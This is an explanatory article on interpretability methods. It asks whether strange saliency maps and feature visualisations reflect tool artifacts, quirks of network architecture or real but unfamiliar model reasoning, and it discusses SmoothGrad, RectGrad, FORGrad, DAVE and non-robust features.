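# Telling tool errors from unfamiliar model reasoning in interpretability results

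## Why a strange explanation can be read in more than one way

Interpretability research tries to work out how a trained AI model arrives at its outputs. Its tools produce explanations such as a photograph with some pixels highlighted, a ranking of the words that influenced a decision, or a label for an internal part of the model. Many of these explanations make sense immediately, but others are strange. The highlighted pixels may be scattered over the background, or the internal part may respond to inputs with no common feature that anyone can name. A strange explanation may be the result of a tool error, or it may accurately describe a model that performs its task in a way people do not.

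Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) wrote in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that they could not think of an experimental test that would distinguish a misbehaving model from a misbehaving tool. Du, Liu and Hu (2018), in *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning*, called it "extremely hard" to tell which of the two caused an unexpected explanation. This is difficult partly because the model and the tool are not the only possible causes.

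### What a tool takes in and gives out

A neural network turns numbers into other numbers. For an image classifier, the input is the brightness of every pixel and the output is a score for each label, perhaps 0.9 for "wolf" and 0.1 for "husky". The network computes these scores through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and applies a simple rule, such as replacing anything negative with zero. A training program sets the weights automatically. It feeds in examples with known answers, measures the error, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it, and repeats this many thousands of times. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out that the resulting network is an odd object of study, because researchers can read every weight exactly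 and repeat any experiment perfectly, and still not know how the network does its task.

A network's *activations* are the numbers its units output for a particular input. A *gradient* measures how fast an output would change if one number, such as the brightness of a pixel, changed by a tiny amount. *Feature* is a looser term that can mean either a piece of the input, such as a pixel or a word, or a property the network represents internally, such as furriness, which usually involves many units at once.

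An interpretability tool reduces some of this material to something small enough for a person to read. An attribution tool takes the network, one input and a baseline that represents an absent input, typically a black image. In the notation of Sundararajan and colleagues, the network is a function F from n input numbers to a score between 0 and 1, the input is x and the baseline is x′. The tool returns n numbers (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ is the contribution of pixel i to the score. Plotting these numbers as an image gives a heatmap. A *sensitivity map* is a common kind of heatmap that shows how strongly each pixel affects the output, and it is usually computed from gradients.

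A *probe* is a small classifier trained to detect a concept from a network's activations. Researchers choose the concept, such as whether a photograph contains snow, label many inputs for it, and train the probe on the activations those inputs produce. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the concept, but not that the network uses it. To test whether the network uses it, researchers need an *intervention*, in which they change the input or the activations and check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that a pattern of activations represents snow only if a probe can detect snow from it, removing the snow information hurts the network's performance, and inserting that information makes the network more likely to mistake a snowless scene for a snowy one.

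Every tool also has a *prior*, an assumption about what a good explanation looks like. A sparse autoencoder, for example, is a network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Anyone who uses one assumes that features combine by addition and that only a few are active at a time. The autoencoder will still return a short sum if the model does not work that way.

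### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

An explanation is *faithful* if it matches what the model computes and *plausible* if it looks right to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, criticized researchers for confusing the two. They also argued that faithfulness comes in degrees, because an explanation approximates the model and so loses information. Two programs can reach the same answers by different steps, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition also requires the explanation's intermediate steps to match the model's activations layer by layer.

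In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) deliberately trained a flawed classifier to tell wolves from huskies, which makes it a convenient test case. In the 20 training photographs, every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

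Suppose this classifier calls a husky a wolf because of the snow in the photograph, and a tool produces a heatmap to explain the prediction. A heatmap that highlights the snow is faithful, but it looks wrong to someone who expects ears and muzzles. One that highlights the muzzle is plausible but false. One that highlights scattered pixels in the fur, none of which affects the score, is neither faithful nor plausible. The snow heatmap is both faithful and plausible to a reader who has seen the training photographs and so expects the classifier to rely on snow.

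Whether an explanation seems plausible depends on the reader's background. Ribeiro and colleagues showed 27 graduate students ten of the classifier's predictions, two of which were wrong. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 named snow as a possible cue. After they saw explanations for the same pictures, 3 trusted it and 25 named snow. The researchers chose students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning because the task requires some familiarity with misleading correlations. Readers without that background might well have blamed the tool.

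Even a faithful heatmap shows only which region of an image mattered, so the reader has to infer what about that region mattered. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022) gives the example of a reader who concludes that the whiskers in an image were the cause, although whiskers are not part of the explanation. Similarly, highlighted snow could mean that the model responded to snow, to whiteness, or to any pale strip along the lower edge, and the wolf classifier did respond to light backgrounds as well.

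People cannot check by eye whether an explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Measuring whether explanations help people do their jobs does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words whenever a text model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would learn when to trust the model, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how it reached its answers.

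### Where a strange result can come from

The most obvious possible cause of a strange explanation is the tool. A pattern that comes from the tool rather than from what the model computes is a *method artifact*, and it can arise even when the arithmetic is correct. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Its output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a tool that uses the gradient there reports that x contributed nothing, although x is the only input and raised the output from 0 to 1. Their own method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the path from a baseline (here 0) to the input (here 2) and multiplies by the distance between them. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the rest, so the method attributes ½ × 2 =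 1 to x, which is the whole change in output.

The plain gradient correctly measured the effect of a tiny change to the input, but that was the wrong thing to measure. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many failures of attribution to unstated choices like this one, including the choice of baseline. Whether the speckled maps that raw gradients produce for photographs are another example has long been disputed. An artifact of the method should not change how much we trust the model.

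A pattern can also come from the network's architecture, the arrangement of layers and operations that engineers fix before training. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) cites the checkerboard textures that early image-generating networks left on their pictures. The textures came from the step size with which one operation moves across the image, combined with the data, and engineers could remove them by replacing that operation. A tool that shows such a grid inside a classifier may be reporting correctly, but the grid carries no information about wolves or huskies, so it is no reason to trust the classifier more or less.

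Buckner describes a wider category, the *processing artefact*, which is a systematic pattern that arises when a network processes data and is neither random noise nor a property of the data alone. Lens flare is an everyday example. It is not part of the scene, but it shows where the light is. Buckner also gives a personal example. On one cycling route in Germany, sunlight flickering through a particular forest reliably gave Buckner a visual migraine, which happened nowhere else in the country. The migraine's jagged aura predicted the forest perfectly without being a feature of it. A model that relies on such a pattern can be accurate for as long as the conditions that create it hold, so a user needs to know where the pattern comes from.

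In the snow example, the tool is right and the model is bad. A *shortcut* is a rule that works on the data a model was trained and tested on but fails when conditions change, so high test scores don't rule one out. Ribeiro and colleagues also describe a text classifier that distinguished writing on Christianity from writing on atheism with 94.0% accuracy on its original test set but 57.3% on web pages gathered elsewhere. In such cases, the strange explanation is a reason not to trust the model outside its original conditions.

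The model may instead be using an *unfamiliar concept*, a distinction that people do not yet make but might learn. Buckner compares this to birds with four kinds of colour receptor, which can see stark contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dull to most humans. Those contrasts are real, so it would be wrong to call them errors of the bird's eye. If a model works this way, its strangeness is not a reason to distrust it. How far to trust it depends on how well it performs on new data, and users have to accept that they cannot yet follow its reasons.

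Sometimes an explanation looks strange because the reader doesn't know enough about the data. Du and colleagues describe a model built to predict which pneumonia patients would die. One of its rules was that asthma lowers the risk. The model consisted of readable rules, so the strange result couldn't have come from a separate interpretability tool. The rule was also true of the records, because hospitals had treated asthma patients more aggressively and those patients did better. Someone who knew how the hospitals treated asthma could have explained it. But the same rule would become a dangerous shortcut if a hospital used the predictions to decide who could go home, because asthma patients would then lose the treatment that had lowered their risk. Whether a result counts as a shortcut or a gap in the reader's knowledge can therefore depend on how the model will be used.

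### Concepts the model has and people lack

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) uses set notation to describe the mismatch between models and people, with M for what a machine knows and H for what people know. M ∩ H is what both know, H − M is what only people know, and M − H is what only the machine knows. Snow belongs to M ∩ H, because people already had the concept and were surprised only that the classifier relied on it, but a method artifact belongs to neither M nor H.

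Schut and colleagues complain that interpretability research has mostly tried to force all of M into the overlap. Some tools can hardly avoid this. A probe, for example, can look only for concepts that somebody has labelled, so it can never identify a concept in M − H for what it is. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, doubt that even the concepts in the overlap are as shared as they look. Their example is a single unit in a language model that OpenAI researchers named the "sentiment neuron" because its activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues prefer to write sentiment with a subscript M, as a reminder that the machine's concept probably differs from the human one in systematic ways.

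Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the same sets, which they call C_M and C_H, and distinguish between the concepts that the machine has and humans lack. People may come to understand some of these through effort, translation or a good explanation. *Alien concepts* are the ones that matter to the model's behaviour and that nobody can effectively translate into human terms. Other writers use "alien" more loosely. Hewitt and colleagues describe some chess concepts that grandmasters learned from a program as "alien, but learnable", which is a contradiction under the stricter definition. It is also much harder to establish that a concept is alien in the stricter sense, because that means predicting that every future attempt to explain it will fail, and one baffling heatmap is poor evidence for that. Whether any such concepts exist is an open question.

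### What each mistake costs

Dismissing an accurate report as a tool error hides how the model works. Someone who dismisses the highlighted snow as a glitch will keep using a wolf detector that is really responding to snow. If the model has found something real in M − H, people also miss knowledge they could have learned.

Someone who accepts a false result credits a model with reasoning it doesn't do. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that predicted the emotional content of the photographs, because the researchers had made many comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes the same exercise on a version of the language model BERT that had random weights and so had learned nothing. Given 300 sentences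 from film reviews, the analysis still found activations that correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe predicted this with better than trivial accuracy.

False reports that look sensible can do more harm than baffling ones, because nobody questions them. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that the worst case may be a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that is not the model's actual reason. The law can add pressure to produce such explanations. As Chung, Chung and colleagues point out in *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), US credit law requires lenders to give rejected applicants the specific principal reasons. A lender who takes those reasons from a plausible but false heatmap will appear to comply but give the applicant false reasons.

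"The model has a concept that people lack" fits any unreadable picture, so the picture alone cannot be evidence for it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), which is about a recent kind of tool that puts a language model's activations into words, requires that a check on an explanation be able to refute it, and the same condition applies here. One such check is to randomise the network's weights and run the tool again. If the picture stays the same, it cannot be about anything the network learned. *Neural Network Attributions* (2019) therefore goes too far in calling it impossible to tell whether a bad heatmap comes from the tool or from the network. But a tool that passes this check may still be wrong about the model.

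## Gradient maps and the decision to smooth them

The sensitivity map, which many papers call a saliency map, is the simplest attribution tool. If S_c(x) is the classifier's score for label c on an image x, the map is the derivative of that score with respect to every pixel:

M_c(x) = ∂S_c(x)/∂x

Researchers usually plot the size of each entry as brightness. In a map of an animal photo, bright specks are usually scattered over the sky and grass as well as the animal, though they are somewhat denser around the animal. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still describes raw maps as noisy. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) wrote that "a priori we cannot determine" whether the noise reflects a truth about how networks classify images or something more superficial. They allowed that the scattered pixels might really be central to the decision. They then proposed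 a method for removing the specks from the maps, which researchers still use.

### Averaging over noisy copies

Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the gradient fluctuates sharply with tiny changes to the image. They moved in a straight line from one photograph towards a copy with added random noise too faint for a person to see. The network classified every image along the line correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel's red, green and blue values changed a great deal. Smilkov and colleagues called such variation "essentially meaningless" and reasoned that a local average of the gradient would be more informative than its value at one point.

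Their method, SmoothGrad, makes n copies of the image, adds fresh Gaussian noise εᵢ with standard deviation σ to each, computes a map for each copy and averages the maps:

M̂_c(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ M_c(x + εᵢ)

The user has to choose the noise level σ and the number of copies n. Smilkov and colleagues (2017) found that noise of 10% to 20% of the range between the darkest and brightest pixel values gave the best-looking maps, and that using more than about 50 copies made little visible difference. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) used 10% noise and 50 copies, and gave "more visually appealing" heatmaps as one reason for smoothing.

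In 2017, Smilkov and colleagues also evaluated maps mainly by eye, because they had no known right answer to compare them with. They judged whether the highlights fell on the object rather than the background in a random sample of 200 images. SmoothGrad did better than raw gradients and integrated gradients. They also checked whether the map for each label picked out the right object in pictures containing two. The first criterion measures plausibility, so an accurate map of the snow-based wolf classifier would fail it by highlighting the snow.

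Some of what appears in these maps is clearly an artifact of how they are plotted. A few pixels have such large gradients that the rest of the map looks black unless the user caps those values. Some methods multiply the map by the image, and Smilkov and colleagues pointed out that an edge in the photograph can then appear in the heatmap even if the sensitivity map has no edge there. If the software stores black as zero, such a map can never highlight a black ball, however much the classifier relies on it. It is harder to tell whether the specks are also artifacts, and Smilkov and colleagues presented their explanation of them as a conjecture.

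### What the average deletes

A function of one pixel is enough to show what smoothing does. Let x be the pixel's brightness, from 0 to 1, and let the score be

f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(500x)

The function f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(500x) looks like a straight line on a graph because the sine term never moves it by more than 0.01. Its derivative is 1 + 5 cos(500x), which swings between −4 and 6. The true trend has a slope of 1, so at most points the raw gradient mainly reflects the sine term.

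Averaging over Gaussian noise leaves the 1 alone and multiplies the wiggle's part by exp(−500²σ²/2). With σ = 0.01 that factor is exp(−12.5), or about 0.000004, and the smoothed gradient is 1 everywhere to four decimal places. This took noise of only 1% of the brightness range, a tenth of the lowest level that Smilkov and colleagues recommended. (The calculation assumes infinitely many noisy copies. With 50, the average would typically still be off by about 0.5, so some of the speckle left in a real SmoothGrad map may come from the sampling.)

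Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, describe the general case. Taking a gradient amplifies each wiggle in proportion to its frequency, and averaging over noise suppresses the fastest wiggles most. For a wiggle of frequency k, the two effects multiply to k·exp(−k²σ²/2), which is largest at k = 1/σ. The noise setting σ therefore determines which scale of variation the map shows, and two settings can give contradictory maps. Suppose a second pixel adds 2y to the score. At x = 0, the first pixel's gradient is 6 before smoothing and 1 after, while the second's is 2 in both cases, so smoothing reverses their ranking. Mehrpanah and colleagues warn that users are tempted to try settings until the explanation looks the way they think it should.

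Neither ranking contains a mistake. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* states that the SmoothGrad average is the exact gradient of a smoothed model, whose score for an image is the original model's average score over noisy copies of that image. SmoothGrad therefore accurately describes a closely related model. The average is no longer that gradient if the software takes absolute values before averaging, as some versions do. In the example above, the average would then be about 3.2, because the positive and negative swings would no longer cancel.

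Whether the deleted part matters depends on how large a change the user is asking about. Between the bottom of one wiggle and the top of the next, x rises by about 0.006, less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. Over that step the wiggle adds 0.02 to the score and the trend adds 0.006, so the wiggle accounts for roughly three quarters of the effect. If x goes from 0.2 to 0.7, the trend adds 0.5 and the wiggle still adds no more than 0.02. A user can probably ignore the wiggle when asking why a clear photograph of a husky got its label, but not when asking whether an invisible edit could change that label, because a photograph has many thousands of pixel values and an attacker can shift each one slightly in the direction that favors the change. Smilkov and colleagues noted that other researchers had used pixels with unusually large gradients to build such edits.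 The deleted part would also matter if it helped to predict the right label, as the non-robust features in a later section do.

### Irrelevant features that pass through the network

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, found it troubling that people kept building attribution methods on untested claims about the noise. They proposed that the noise instead arises because networks do not filter out irrelevant features. A ReLU unit blocks only negative values, so a unit that responds to grass passes its output on whether or not grass matters for the label, and the gradient returns along the same route. Backpropagation can then enlarge small background values in the gradient as it multiplies them at each layer on the way to the pixels.

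Kim and colleagues replaced the top left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, with a 10 × 10 patch of random values. The patch carried no information about an image's class, and accuracy hardly changed. The saliency maps still highlighted that corner, and Kim and colleagues concluded that such maps can be "untruthful".

That conclusion does not follow, because the map may have been correct. The patch is irrelevant to the task, but the gradient measures the model's sensitivity, and a model can be sensitive to pixels that carry no information. In the version of the experiment that Kim and colleagues scored numerically, every image had the same patch. Those pixels never varied during training, so no training error could push the network to ignore them.

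Kim and colleagues' other experiment is better evidence because it intervenes on the model. In 100 correctly classified images, they switched off internal activations belonging to either the object or the background and measured the correct label's lead over the runner-up. Switching off object activations reduced the lead more. But the network seemed to pass background features forward about as readily as object features, though they judged this only by looking at the activations. If this account is right, the background specks reflect real features in the network that are mostly unimportant to its classification.

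Their remedy, RectGrad, changes which units pass the gradient backwards. Ordinary backpropagation passes it through every ReLU unit with a positive activation. RectGrad passes it only where the activation multiplied by the incoming gradient exceeds a threshold, which the user sets as a percentile for each layer. In most of their comparisons, only the top 2% of units passed the gradient. The maps are clean, but the threshold is a strong prior. For photographs of a cabbage butterfly, settings between the 80th and 90th percentiles showed the butterfly along with flowers and grass, while settings above the 95th showed the spots on its wings. A reader checking whether the model uses the flowers would therefore reach different conclusions at different settings. *Fusion-CAM* (2026) makes a similar but cruder assumption. It sets the lowest values in a heatmap to zero because they typically lie in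 the background.

Kim and colleagues also tested the maps quantitatively. They replaced the pixels that each method ranked highest with a constant, retrained a classifier on the altered images and measured its remaining accuracy. They also ran the reverse test, replacing the lowest-ranked pixels. Lower scores are better in both columns.

| Ranking of pixels | Highest-ranked removed | Lowest-ranked removed |
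|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.5562 | 0.4438 |
| Raw gradient | 0.5568 | 0.4455 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.5536 | 0.4444 |
| RectGrad | 0.5385 | 0.3382 |

SmoothGrad does about as well as a random order, which is sobering because people adopted it for maps that looked right. But the test is flawed because the retrained classifiers are new networks. Their accuracy shows where the images hold information about the label, which may not be where the original network found it.

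### Grids that come from downsampling

Some of the pattern in gradient maps is too regular for either account to explain. Image networks shrink the picture as they process it, often with a *stride-2 convolution*. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the results. With a stride of 2, the kernel moves two pixels at a time.

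*Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt et al., 2024) gives an example small enough to work by hand. The image is 16 × 16 pixels, all equal to 1. The kernel is 2 × 2, with weights 1 and 1 in the top row and 1 and −1 in the bottom row. The kernel moves two pixels at a time, so it covers the image in 64 separate blocks. Each block gives 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2, and the outputs sum to 128. Each pixel is multiplied by exactly one weight, so the derivative of the sum with respect to a pixel is that weight. In every block, three pixels get 1 and the bottom right one gets −1. Plotted as an image, the gradient is a regular grid of dark dots on a uniform background.

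The gradient is exact, so raising a dark pixel by 0.1 lowers the sum by 0.1, and raising its neighbour increases the sum. The grid is a true property of the function, and because the function is linear, every picture produces the same dots. The grid results from the stride that an engineer chose. With a stride of 1, all four weights would apply to every pixel away from the border, each of those pixels would have a gradient of 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2, and the grid would vanish.

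SmoothGrad cannot remove this pattern because the gradient is the same at every input, so averaging over noisy copies gives the same grid. "Frequency" here can refer to how the score fluctuates as a single pixel's brightness changes, as in the one-pixel example, or to how the map fluctuates from pixel to pixel across the image, as in the stride-2 grid. Input noise averages away the first kind of fluctuation, but removing the grid requires blurring the map or changing the network.

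Herdt and colleagues chose to change the network, and they worked with maps of its hidden layers, where the grid is strong. In one version, they replaced the stride-2 steps with smoother ones trained to match the originals. The accuracy of ResNet50, a standard image classifier, fell only from 76.15% to 76.05%, and across four networks the gradient maps became 12.6% less jagged on average. In another version, they ran each stride-2 step on four slightly shifted copies of its input and averaged the outputs. This gave the smoothest maps, but accuracy on ResNet34, a smaller network in the same family, fell from 73.29% to 53.25%, so the original network evidently depended on which weight was applied to which pixel.

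The deletion test supports the same conclusion. It removes the highest-ranked pixels first and records how quickly the model's score drops, so a lower result is better. With DeepLift, another attribution method, the imitation network's maps scored 11.8% worse than the original's. They scored 2.14% better on the opposite test, which starts from a blurred image and restores pixels. Herdt and colleagues suggest that the original network actually gives some pixels more weight because of the downsampling. If so, removing the grid makes the map easier to read for a user looking for the tumour, but it also hides how the model weights those pixels.

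### Whether the high frequencies can go

*Max-pooling* is another way to shrink an image. It keeps only the largest value in each small block, so the gradient passes back to that value's position and the other positions get zero. Average-pooling spreads the gradient evenly across the block. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024) measured how much fine-grained variation the gradient contained at each layer of ResNet50 and found a jump wherever the network downsampled. An untrained ResNet50 had a similar profile, so training could not be the source. Replacing max-pooling with average-pooling reduced the effect.

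They then tested whether the fine detail does any work. For a small change ε to the image, the gradient predicts the new score as

f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + ε·∇f(x)

Muzellec and colleagues removed the high spatial frequencies from ∇f, at cut-offs from 224 (no filtering) down to 5 (nearly everything removed), and measured how much worse the prediction became. On ResNet50, the error stayed close to that of the full gradient, but it was clearly larger when they replaced the gradient with zeros, shuffled values or random noise. On two newer networks, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, they compared the controls with the most heavily filtered gradient. Zeros and shuffled values produced around ten times its error, and random smooth blobs, which have low frequencies but no information, produced at least twice its error. They concluded that the high frequencies are uninformative and can count as noise.

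The result holds for the perturbations tested. But if ε contains only high frequencies, the filtered gradient predicts no change in the score, even if the network's actual score changes. An attacker looking for invisible edits would try exactly these perturbations, and an average over other perturbations is weak evidence about them.

Their filtering method, FORGrad, picks the cut-off that gives the best *faithfulness* score, which is the result of the pixel-restoring test minus that of the deletion test. On fresh images, filtering raised the score of raw gradients on ResNet50 from 0.18 to 0.28 and that of SmoothGrad from 0.23 to 0.37. Two related methods that already average squared gradients or measure their variance gained nothing. A second metric, μFidelity, did not improve either, and raw gradients went from 0.40 to 0.39. Muzellec and colleagues blame the metric, and some evidence supports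 this, since meaningless random maps scored 0.31 on it when speckled and 0.14 when smooth. However, they chose the cut-off to maximise faithfulness, the measure that improved. *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (2025) objects that FORGrad uses one cut-off for every image and can only suppress the high frequencies, and proposes perturbing the low and high bands separately.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, take nearly the opposite view. They argue that a grainy map reflects a network's real reliance on high-frequency information, and they blame the sharp corner in ReLU. They trained networks that were identical except that some used a rounded version of ReLU, and stopped training at a set accuracy. On Imagenette, a ten-class set of photographs, the graininess of the raw maps was 0.390 on their scale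 with ReLU and 0.202 with the rounded version. SmoothGrad reduced the ReLU network's figure only to 0.286. The rounded network's cleaner maps were also plain gradients of the model in use, whereas SmoothGrad's maps described a smoothed stand-in for the model.

Their measure of unfaithfulness, the "explanation gap", is the distance between a method's map and the raw gradient. Raw gradients get the best possible score, zero, by definition, so the measure can't be used to test whether the raw gradient was the right thing to look at. The training experiment is more persuasive because it shows that a network can reach the same preset accuracy with far less of this fine structure. But since accuracy was capped, the experiment doesn't show whether the ReLU network could have used the extra structure to go higher.

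The two groups disagree less than they seem to. Mehrpanah and colleagues are right that the fine structure belongs to the function the network computes, but most of it may be useless for predicting the effect of ordinary changes to the input, as Muzellec and colleagues found. Calling it "noise" implies both that it is false and that it is unimportant, and the evidence supports only the second claim.

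### Vision transformers

Much of this work concerns convolutional networks, but many newer image models are *vision transformers*. These cut the picture into square patches and use a mechanism called attention to set how much each patch draws on the others. They have no max-pooling, and filtering helps them less. For one vision transformer, FORGrad raised the faithfulness score of raw gradients only from 0.09 to 0.10. But their maps often show a grid that matches the patches.

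Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, start from the fact that each layer of a transformer multiplies its input by weights that themselves depend on the input. With a single number, the layer is F(x) = w(x)·x, and the product rule gives

F′(x) = w(x) + w′(x)·x

The first term is the weight that the layer applied. The second reflects how that weight would shift if the input changed, and it can be much larger than the first. If w(x) = 1 + 0.01 sin(500x), the weight stays within 1% of 1, but the second term can be as large as 5 for inputs near x = 1. DAVE discards the second term. It then rotates copies of the image by up to 20 degrees either way, computes a map for each, rotates the maps back and averages them. Averaging preserves patterns that follow the object and blurs out a grid fixed to the frame. The method also adds Gaussian noise to the copies, as SmoothGrad does, and uses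 50 samples in all.

Wróbel and colleagues accept that the patterns they remove contribute to the model's behaviour. They argue that a pattern which hardly varies between images cannot explain a particular prediction, and that seems right for the patch grid. Dropping the second term is riskier. Suppose an output is g(a)·b, where a controls how much of b gets through. DAVE holds g(a) fixed, so it gives b all the credit, even if changing a would reverse the decision. Attention works partly in this way. If patches of snow only directed a model's attention towards the muzzle, DAVE would highlight the muzzle and not the snow.

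Most of the published evidence for DAVE could not reveal such an error. Wróbel and colleagues tested four standard transformers, including DeiT-III, on whether the brightest point of the map falls on the labelled object. On DeiT-III, DAVE scored 65.76%, against 53.84% for the next best method and 31.48% for SmoothGrad. This again tests whether the map is where people expect it to be. On two of the models, they also deleted pixels from the least important upwards, and the score for the predicted label stayed high for longer with DAVE's ranking than with any competing method's. This is stronger evidence because the test could have revealed the error. If these models had relied heavily on pixels that only steer attention, DAVE would have ranked those pixels low, the test would have deleted them early, and the score would have dropped.

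## Images generated to show what a network detects

A heatmap explains one prediction about one image. Feature visualisation is a more general tool that generates a synthetic picture of what a chosen unit responds to. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, set out what became the standard recipe. The program starts from an image x of random noise and keeps the network's weights fixed. It computes the gradient of the unit's activation a(x) with respect to every pixel, then moves each pixel a small step η in the direction that raises the activation:

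x ← x + η∇a(x)

Olah and colleagues repeated this step 2,560 times. The target can also be a label's score or a *channel*, which is a set of units that apply the same kernel at different positions. For labels, they preferred the raw score to the probability, because the easiest way to raise a label's probability is often to lower the scores of other labels.

A researcher could instead find the real photographs that activate the unit most, but those photographs may share details unrelated to what the unit detects. Optimization can also miss part of what a unit detects, because it usually produces only one extreme example. For one unit, the picture suggested the tops of dogs' heads. When Olah and colleagues generated several pictures at once and rewarded differences between them, they found that the unit responded mostly to fur texture. It also responded to a photograph of a spoon with a similar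 texture and colour. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars. Photographs can confirm this strange result, so it need not be an artifact of the method.

### What each prior removes

Without further constraints, the procedure mostly produces noise and fine repetitive patterns that activate the unit strongly but do not occur in real life. Olah and colleagues linked these patterns to *adversarial examples*, which are images that a network mislabels because of changes too small for people to notice. They did not fully understand the patterns, but traced part of them to strided convolutions and pooling, which also leave grids in gradient maps.

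The noise comes partly from the model itself, not only from failures of the search. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) sampled images that CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, accepts as fitting descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom". All of them looked like noise to people. If most images that satisfy the model look like this, a prior largely determines which one the reader sees.

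A frequency penalty lowers an image's score for differences between neighbouring pixels, or blurs the image at every step. It removes fine noise but also discourages sharp edges, so it could erase the correct picture for a unit that detects fine stripes.

Another approach is to move the image slightly before each step. Olah and colleagues shifted it by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again. This suppresses patterns that work only at an exact position. For example, shifting a fine checkerboard by one pixel turns it into its negative, so steps that build the checkerboard tend to cancel out.

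The strongest priors come from a second network trained to generate realistic images. These give the most photographic results, but the reader may not be able to tell which details came from the classifier and which from the generator. A generator whose training images showed wolves only in snow might add a wolf to the picture for a unit that detects snow.

The rule for taking optimization steps can also affect the generated image. Olah and colleagues rescaled the steps so that fine detail built up more slowly. In theory, this changes how the search proceeds but not which images are best, yet it reduced high-frequency patterns even without any other prior. They could not tell whether the rescaling only sped up the search or also acted as a prior.

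Researchers still use these methods. *SALVE* (2025) combines a smoothness penalty with random transformations to picture the features of a sparse autoencoder. *Probing the Probes* (2025) generates images for concepts read from a network's activations. It reports that plain optimization often produces artifacts like those in adversarial examples, and it uses the 2017 recipe.

### Whether the priors hide predictive features

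Olah and colleagues described the fine patterns as a kind of cheating. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that priors of this kind, including SmoothGrad's, hide predictive features that ordinary models use.

Ilyas and colleagues argue that because training rewards accuracy, a classifier will use any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it. Ordinary datasets contain *non-robust features*, which predict the right label but can be reversed by a change too small to notice. To test whether classifiers learn these features, the researchers trained networks on images whose labels matched only such features, and the networks still performed well on ordinary test images. A faithful explanation of a model that relies on non-robust features has to include them, but people cannot make sense of them. No explanation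 can therefore be both faithful and meaningful to people while the model relies on these features, so the remedy has to involve training.

There is good evidence that models use non-robust features, meaning features that a small change to the image can reverse. The claim that priors such as smoothness penalties and random shifts remove these features is weaker, because the experiments show what a classifier can learn from and do not measure what the priors remove. A smoothness penalty acts on how quickly brightness varies across the image, which is a different property from non-robustness. For example, a faint tint over the whole image could be non-robust and still survive any amount of blurring.

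Some of the deleted patterns may also carry no information about the class. The grids from downsampling are the clearest candidates, since Muzellec and colleagues found a similar high-frequency profile in an untrained network. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that Preetum Nakkiran had built adversarial examples from which a new classifier could learn nothing useful. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), they agreed that adversarial examples can come from "bugs", such as overfitting to a limited training set, as well as from useful features. A bug is still a fact about the model, and an attacker can exploit it, but deleting it from a picture does not hide how the model gets its correct answers.

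Nakkiran's result suggests a way to test whether the prior removed predictive patterns. A researcher could add the removed patterns faintly to photographs of other things, label each photograph by its pattern, and train a new network on the photographs. If that network did well on unaltered photographs, the patterns are predictive. Failure would be weaker evidence that they aren't, since the network might not have learned them.

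I'd also question the premise that people cannot make sense of non-robust features.

A pattern too faint to see might still be understandable, although Ilyas and colleagues call non-robust features brittle "and (thus) incomprehensible". Engstrom and colleagues welcomed experiments by Gabriel Goh that began to visualize useful non-robust features in linear models. A smoothed image can also accurately show part of what a unit detects, as long as readers don't take it for the whole.

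### Changing the model instead of the tool

*Adversarial training* is meant to stop the model from relying on these features. For each training image, the program searches for the small change that most increases the error, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the changed image. The unsmoothed gradients of networks trained this way often show the outlines of objects.

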